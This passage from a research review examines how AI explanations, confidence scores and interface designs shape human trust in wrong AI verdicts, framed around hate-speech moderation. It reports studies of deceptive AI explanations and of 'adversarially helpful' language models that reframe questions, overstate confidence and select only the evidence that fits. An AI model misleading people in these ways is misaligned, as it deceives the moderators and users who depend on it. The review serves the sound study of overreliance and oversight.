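Most of the harm came from the verdict, though. A wrong verdict shifted belief by 0.71 points on false headlines and 1.01 on true ones, and the reason added another 0.25 in each case. For true headlines, Danry and colleagues report a fall of 1.72 points from the verdict and a further 0.72 from the reason, which overstates the change in belief because those coefficients measure how far the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones.

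The paper's title makes a different comparison, between deceptive and honest explanations. Deceptive ones changed people's ratings more, by 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. That does not show that people found them more convincing, because someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to change their rating when the AI agrees, however good its explanation is.

On trivia, explanations did not make wrong verdicts significantly more convincing. This is easy to miss in the study's preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), because it pools both groups into a sample of 1,192 but describes the effect on headlines. The published paper bases its main claims on the 589 people who judged headlines. People may have had no way to reason about the trivia and accepted the verdict with or without an explanation. Errors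 in the answer key may also be part of the reason. The preprint's example item treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and counts the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are in fact orange.

People can't tell from a headline alone whether the event happened, but a moderator can read the whole post. The headline results therefore apply best to explanations that depend on outside facts, such as a claim that a number is an extremist code. They probably overstate the danger for the parking post, where the moderator can see what the insult is about.

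Highlights had no comparable effect in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis with 70 participants. They judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, then judged again after seeing a RoBERTa classifier's verdict, which was wrong on ten of the items. The study rotated the items among several displays. Two of these showed the verdict and its score, and differed only in whether they also included SHAP highlights.

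| | Verdict alone | Verdict with SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched a wrong verdict | 85 of 140 (60.7%) | 86 of 140 (61.4%) |
| Final answer matched a right verdict | 192 of 210 (91.4%) | 191 of 210 (91.0%) |
| Changed their first answer | 21.1% | 20.9% |
| Average rise in confidence (out of 100) | 5.1 | 8.1 |

Without any AI verdict, people changed only 3.1% of their answers on a second look, so the verdict clearly influenced them. The highlights seem only to have added some confidence. Yao's margin of error is wide enough that the true difference in agreement with wrong verdicts could be eight or nine points, but Carton and colleagues found the same thing with toxic comments and a larger sample. Yao's task also resembles moderation in form, with a classifier's verdict and coloured words on a short text, so the two results support each other.

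### Persuasive wording

If explanations mislead people by being persuasive, more persuasive ones should mislead them more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people and GPT-4o. Participants saw a table of facts about a person and predicted whether that person earned more than a certain amount or had passed a school course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw a short explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

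The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. They raised agreement with the AI, most clearly when they were neutral. The result for the persuasive style was borderline, and agreement fell back with the extreme style, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggerated language. People also took longer to decide after reading the extreme versions.

In a follow-up analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw only a prediction agreed with right ones noticeably more often than with wrong ones. With explanations, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. This analysis was not planned, so it is weaker evidence than the rise in overall agreement.

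The task is also the least like moderation of any in this group. A table of facts about a pupil is not enough to determine whether the pupil passed, so even a careful reader cannot confirm the explanation. The result for neutral wording still matters for moderation tools, because most of them would show neutrally worded explanations. A platform that only tells its model to avoid emotional language may not make wrong flags any easier to catch.

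A calm explanation can mislead by leaving things out. A 2024 paper by Ajwani and colleagues on "adversarially helpful" explanations describes several ways language models make wrong answers look right. The models reframe the question, express too much confidence, and select only the evidence that fits. An explanation of the flag on the post about parking could do this in a neutral tone by not mentioning the parking.

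### Errors that readers can see

Some wrong explanations include information that shows they are wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, which was right half the time. The answers had an explanation by GPT-4o, links to three sources, both, or neither. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy on right and wrong AI answers.

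| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without help, people did worse than random guessing because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Taken alone, the smaller rise could be due to chance, but it fits the pattern in the other experiments. Participants rated the quality of the explanations almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51).

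Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's people, but the populations it listed were about 213 million and 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so these three answers may have been less believable for other reasons. Comparing how often people agreed with the same three answers when they had no explanation would help settle this.

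The experiment on headlines supports the same conclusion. People believed false headlines about a third of a point less when a deceptive explanation did not logically support its verdict than when it did. Readers can notice faulty logic without knowing whether the headline is true. On true headlines, however, faulty logic made no significant difference.

These findings fit the results for step-by-step explanations of hateful tweets and Fok and Weld's argument about checking. They carry over to moderation fairly well, because moderators can notice a contradiction without agreeing on what counts as hateful. But noticing contradictions protects them only from badly made explanations, since a consistent explanation of a wrong flag would contain no contradiction to notice.

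Sources let people check an answer against something other than its explanation. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding an explanation raised agreement to 76.9%, undoing most of the benefit, possibly because it made checking seem unnecessary. People opened a source for 27.9% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 22.1% of those with one, although the overall effect of explanations on clicking fell just short of statistical significance.

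Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no sources. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Kim and colleagues also found that the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

In content moderation, the closest equivalent to a source is the surrounding conversation or the relevant policy clause. A link to the message a post replies to could show whether the author was quoting someone. A policy clause would help less with a borderline post, since two moderators can apply the same clause differently.

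### Experiments with different results

A 2026 experiment on law-school admission questions seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues. People answered more accurately with explanations from a language model than with any other kind of help (72.5%). The explanations also helped them recover from the AI's errors most often, though still less than half the time (47.5%).

Explanations of answers to admission questions are unusually easy to check because everything the reader needs is on the page. For example, a reader can go back to an argument and see whether it makes the assumption described in the explanation. Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of question and got the opposite result, so being able to check cannot be enough by itself. Only about 2% of their participants on this task described using the explanations to check the AI. It may also matter who or what wrote the explanations.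 In the earlier study, a person who knew the answer was wrong wrote each bad argument to be as neat as the good ones. A language model that reaches a wrong answer by itself may leave a visible gap in its reasoning.

The more hopeful result should apply to posts that the classifier misreads, for example by taking a quoted slur for an attack. A moderator can easily compare the explanation "the author calls her a slur" with a post in which someone else said it. The result should apply less to posts where people agree on what the author meant but disagree about whether it is hateful. Rereading an admission question usually helps to find its one best answer, but two moderators who reread a harsh joke about a religion may still disagree.

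People sometimes make the opposite mistake, as in a 2025 lie-detection experiment where they wrongly rejected an AI's confident accusations that someone was lying. A likely explanation is that people tend to believe others unless something makes them suspicious, which favours the person the AI accuses. Bansal and colleagues mention the same tendency in discussing why their participants trusted the AI. Checking the AI's judgement does not explain the result, because a reader usually cannot confirm a lie from the words alone.

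Flagging a post as hate speech, like calling someone a liar, is an accusation, so moderators might give posters the benefit of the doubt. That would protect harmless posts from wrong flags but leave more hateful posts up. The comparison is loose, however, because calling someone a liar based on an AI's judgement is a serious step for a participant in an experiment, while removing posts is a moderator's ordinary work. Crowdworkers who read GPT-3's short arguments that posts were hateful did not show this kind of reluctance to accuse.

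### Feedback and uncertainty

In both the review study and the one on persuasive wording, people learned after each decision whether they had been right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this feedback matters. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an AI adviser, and then answered those five again. They did not know that the researchers had told some advisers to argue only for right answers and others only for wrong ones.

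With feedback after each conversation, people accepted the always-right adviser's answer 67% of the time and the always-wrong adviser's 21% of the time. Without feedback, they accepted the always-right adviser's answer 38% of the time and the always-wrong adviser's 48% of the time, so even after five conversations they were no more suspicious of the adviser that was always wrong.

Feedback can create a different problem when an AI is usually right. In the first of the study's four experiments, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5 (2025) and learned the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the AI was right four times in a row. It then argued for a wrong answer with 24 of these students and persuaded 23 of them. This result is less extreme than it looks, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the students were very unsure, and estimated that about 40% would have switched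 by chance. Still, an accurate classifier's good record could make moderators less careful with its rare wrong flags.

Jones and colleagues also found that talking to the adviser changed far more answers than a bare statement of which option was correct. Moderators who read a fixed explanation beside a post should therefore be somewhat harder to sway than these students were.

However, the students were easier to persuade when they were less confident in their first answer. Moderators are likely to be least confident about borderline posts, which are also the posts on which raters disagree most. An explanation may therefore have the most influence where it is hardest to say whether that influence is harmful, because a moderator who changes their mind may have accepted either a mistake or a reasonable view that differs from the official label.

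Researchers can give participants the correct answer to an exam question, but a platform can only tell moderators what a senior moderator or a majority of raters decided about a disputed post. Moderators could learn from this feedback how often the classifier departs from the platform's reading of its own rules, which would be useful for enforcing them consistently, but not whether that reading was right.

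## Experiments with interfaces designed to reduce misplaced trust

Feedback comes only after a decision, so researchers have also tried to prevent mistakes by changing what people see beforehand. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, distinguishes designs that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves from designs that aim to show how reliable the AI is. Designs of the first kind may give arguments on both sides or hold back the AI's answer until people have given their own. Those of the second kind may show confidence scores. Researchers have tested both-sides arguments and confidence scores on hateful posts, but the evidence below on asking people to answer first comes from other tasks, such as replacing ingredients in a meal and solving exam questions.

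### Arguments for and against several laws

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal posts, and a report has to explain why the post is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues tested whether AI could help people write these reports. They showed each of 450 crowdworkers in Germany a feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. The two illegal posts in each feed were examples of one of four offences: displaying banned symbols, inciting crime, inciting hatred or selling drugs. To report a post, people picked the German law they thought it broke from a list modelled on Facebook's and gave their reasons.

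A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one suggested law, already highlighted, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several laws, with none highlighted. In the two groups with AI, the help was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other. The researchers planted three kinds of error. For a post that incited hatred, the wrong law could be:

- a near miss, such as the law against inciting crime
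- related but too broad, such as the law against insults
- irrelevant, such as the law against forging data

The both-sides display gave stronger supporting arguments for the same wrong law as the single suggestion than for the other laws, so people still had to resist a misleading case.

| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct law when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
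| Chose the correct law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people shown arguments for both sides chose the correct law 28 percentage points more often, a difference far too large to be chance. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse. That drop was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss of about five points. The difference in time was borderline significant.

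The benefit depended on the kind of error. Sekwenz and colleagues report that, for near misses, both-sides arguments made the odds of a correct choice (correct choices divided by wrong ones) about 11 times as high. Across all errors, the percentages in the table give odds about 3.3 times as high. The paper's statistical model implies a ratio of about 4.4 for laws that were too broad and about 0.8 for irrelevant ones, which would mean no benefit for irrelevant laws. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the advantage held for all three kinds of error. A lack of benefit for irrelevant laws is plausible, though, because few people need help to see that a post attacking refugees is not data forgery. Among people who saw a single suggestion, near misses did the most damage, and the both-sides display helped most with those errors.

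### Whether one suggestion was worse than no help

The paper does not report how often the unaided group chose the correct law, so it can't directly show whether a wrong suggestion left people worse off than no help, though it probably did. Each person's two posts were examples of the same offence, and the researchers balanced the order of right and wrong help, so the drop from 86.7% to 46.0% must come mostly from the AI. If right suggestions helped people and wrong ones hurt them, the unaided score would lie between those two figures.

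The missing accuracy figure for unaided people would also help to show why the both-sides display worked. Unlike the single suggestion, it included arguments and did not highlight an answer. If unaided people also chose correctly about 74% of the time, the arguments may have had no effect, and the platform could have protected people from wrong suggestions equally well by leaving the AI out. The GPT-3 experiment on hateful tweets supports this possibility, since people's ratings were almost the same with short arguments for both labels as with no explanation.

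Sekwenz and colleagues did include the unaided group when they measured the quality of people's own reasons. Two trained raters scored the reasons from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including how many of the required legal elements they covered. The three groups did not differ significantly on any quality. The researchers warn in their summary that a single suggestion can make people's reasons worse than no help, but in their results people with a single suggestion scored 0.05 to 0.15 points higher than unaided people on every quality. Those differences are too small to mean much, but they don't support the warning. The groups may have written similar reasons because the form already prompted everyone to mark the relevant text and legal elements.

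A more serious limitation for judging misplaced trust in hate speech classifiers is that the AI gave wrong help only on illegal posts, so it never justified a wrong flag on a harmless one. The researchers also excluded participants who had reported any of the harmless posts. Their results show that both-sides arguments can help people reject a wrong reason for a correct report, which helps send the report to the right place. But a moderator looking at the parking post has to reject the flag itself. Only 71 of the 300 people with AI help saw the posts that incited hatred, and the paper gives no separate results for them.

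Choosing the right law also didn't make people more restrained. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 91.7% of people shown arguments for both sides chose a severe action, such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of people shown a single suggestion, but the difference was not significant. The paper calls these actions over-removal, although the posts were illegal.

### Both sides when readers cannot check the answer

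Palod and colleagues designed their study of exam problems to make the AI's answers hard to check. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation but could rarely solve problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were wrong.

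The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either DeepSeek R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3's defence of the answer, or V3's arguments for and against it. The gap in the table is how much more often people accepted right answers than wrong ones.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
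|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Defence of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the paper's table, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points compared with no explanation and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. People who saw it could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. Only the defence raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by 3.8 points. These results don't support the paper's summary, according to which the reasoning and the defence made people accept answers whether or not they were right, and only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell the difference.

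Palod and colleagues also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% when people saw no explanation, 43.9% with the defence, 41.9% with the full reasoning and 40.9% with both sides, although they write that the reasoning and the defence increased it.

Both-sides arguments produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 7.3 percentage points below the group with no explanation. But each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily separate two groups by up to 14 points. The paper reports no significance tests for these rates. The result agrees with the larger experiment on illegal posts, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

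One of the paper's examples suggests how arguments against a correct answer can mislead people. The AI had solved an integral correctly, so there was no real error to point out, and V3 instead listed mistakes that someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution or forgetting to divide by two. A moderator could get similar objections to a correct flag, for example that the author might be joking. When people said they already knew the answer to a problem, they judged the AI's answer correctly 61.5% of the time with both-sides arguments and 80.0% with no explanation. Few judgements fell into this group, so the difference may be chance, but a platform should check that invented objections don't mislead experienced moderators about easy posts.

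Like the headline results, these findings apply best when moderators need outside facts, such as what a coded number means. In those cases, a fact from a reliable source would be safer than two arguments from a model that may also lack that information.

### Evidence that people have to open

Showing arguments for and against a conclusion can't help people who don't read them. Kornowicz (2024) gave 375 people 20 facts about each of four strangers and asked how likely each stranger was to earn more than the median income (*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*). One group of 91 could click buttons to see evidence for and against, but only 57 of them opened evidence in every round.

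Kornowicz scored the estimates by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the stranger earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People with the buttons averaged 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.185 for people who saw the same evidence automatically. None of these differences was significant. The buttons did slow people down, to 51.7 seconds per estimate compared with 41.3 without help.

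When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without help mentioned 3.08 of the strangers' characteristics on average, while those with the buttons mentioned 1.59. The group with the buttons may only have described their decisions differently, or they may have relied on the AI's arguments instead of studying the facts. A moderator who reads two neat arguments about a post could likewise give less attention to the post.

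In an earlier experiment on house prices, which Kornowicz describes, people saw some evidence for each option without having to ask, and they made better decisions in the same amount of time. The studies differ in several other ways, so the automatic display may not explain the better result. But giving people arguments for both sides doesn't improve decisions in every task.

### Answering before seeing the AI's view

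Moderators who see a flag and its explanation first may never form their own opinion. Asking them to judge the post beforehand is a form of cognitive forcing, which puts a small obstacle in the way of accepting advice automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, and gives the example of doctors who must consider another diagnosis before accepting one.

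In the best-known test with AI, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

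| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Having to answer first, wait or click more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on the same meals. Answering first was not significantly better than waiting or clicking, so any short delay before people accepted the advice may have produced the improvement.

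The obstacles probably also led some people to reject good advice, cancelling most of the benefit. The AI was right for three quarters of the meals, so the overall scores allow a rough estimate of how often people chose correctly when it was right: about 72% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67% with an obstacle.

Newer experiments confirm that having people answer before they see a model's advice gives limited protection against misplaced trust. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer law-school admission questions before seeing advice from GPT-4o (2024). The advice was wrong half the time. Some people got it with a reminder to check it, some got it with the most uncertain words in colour, and some got an argument that left out the final answer. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first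 answer.

| Kind of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to check it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Even after committing to an answer, people switched to ordinary wrong advice more than half the time. Yao found similar behaviour with news items, where people answered first and still ended up agreeing with most of the classifier's wrong verdicts. Overreliance was therefore still common when people answered first, but the experiments can't show how much answering first helped, because neither had a group that saw the advice immediately.

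Colouring uncertain words and leaving out the answer both made people significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people less likely to follow right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder improved both rates, but the evidence for it is weak. Its effect on wrong advice was borderline, and it did not clearly help people choose when to follow advice in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every time, as a moderator would within a day.

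People were poor judges of whether they had used the exam advice well. Their confidence rose more when they had followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice than when they had made the better choice. So asking moderators how sure they are would be an unreliable way to find decisions that need a second look.

### Showing how sure the classifier is

A confidence score can help if the classifier tends to give lower scores to its wrong predictions. Suppose it flags 100 posts, of which 80 are hateful. It gives 60 of the flags high scores, and 57 of those are right. It gives the other 40 low scores, and only 23 of those are right. A moderator who takes extra care with the low-scoring flags will closely check 17 of the 20 mistakes.

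In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence relied on it less when it was wrong and agreed with it more when it was right. Showing people the AI's past performance did not have the same benefit, and they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. How a model words its uncertainty may matter too. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but".

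Other results are less encouraging. In the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was uncertain did not significantly change how they handled the suggestions it explained. Palod and colleagues point to a 2020 study in which confidence scores led people to trust an AI more appropriately but did not make their decisions more accurate, because a score can't show which of several answers with the same score is wrong. In the example of 100 flags, a moderator who sees 60 high-confidence flags still can't tell which three are mistakes.

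Carvallo and colleagues tested confidence scores on hateful posts, and their participants could not tell real probabilities from random ones. Before showing scores, a platform should therefore check, on posts like those in its own queue, that predictions with low scores are wrong more often. Even then, when experienced moderators disagree about a post, a high score may mean only that the classifier has learned the view of the people who labelled its training data.

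### Costs in time, effort and rejected good advice

Protective designs look better in experiments where half the advice is wrong than they would with an accurate classifier. In the experiment on illegal posts, both-sides arguments raised accuracy by 28 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 4.7 points when the AI was right. If those effects held in general, the arguments would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 14% of the time.

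| Share of AI suggestions that are wrong | Accuracy with one suggestion | Accuracy with both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.4% | 78.0% |
| 20% | 78.6% | 80.4% |
| 5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |

The 4.7-point loss may be partly due to chance, so the real turning point could be much lower. A platform might also accept slightly lower accuracy to avoid removing harmless posts.

The extra time is a more certain drawback. GPT-3's short pair of arguments averaged 75 words, which would take about 19 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The Snapchat moderators spent about 18 seconds on an entire decision, so reading both sides could double the time per post. In Bo and colleagues' bean-counting task, leaving out the final answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first estimate. Many seem to have ignored the advice because they would have had to finish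 the calculation themselves.

In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted strangers' incomes and whether defendants would reoffend, with an AI's help. Adding a language model's analysis of the evidence, shown all at once or step by step, did not significantly change their accuracy or their overreliance on the AI.

People may also resist the designs that protect them. In the meal experiment, participants found the system more complex when it included an obstacle, and those who trusted the AI more and liked it better tended to do worse when it was wrong. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, obstacles helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than they helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both parts right rose from 2% to 11% with obstacles. Among the others, it rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.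 A tired moderator near the end of a shift may behave more like the second group.

Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing arguments for both sides only in uncertain or risky cases, such as posts on which the AI has low confidence. This would save a lot of time on obvious posts, but it would not protect people from mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. The parking post had a hate score of 0.90, so a system that adds a second argument only to low-confidence flags would show the moderator only the case for removing it.
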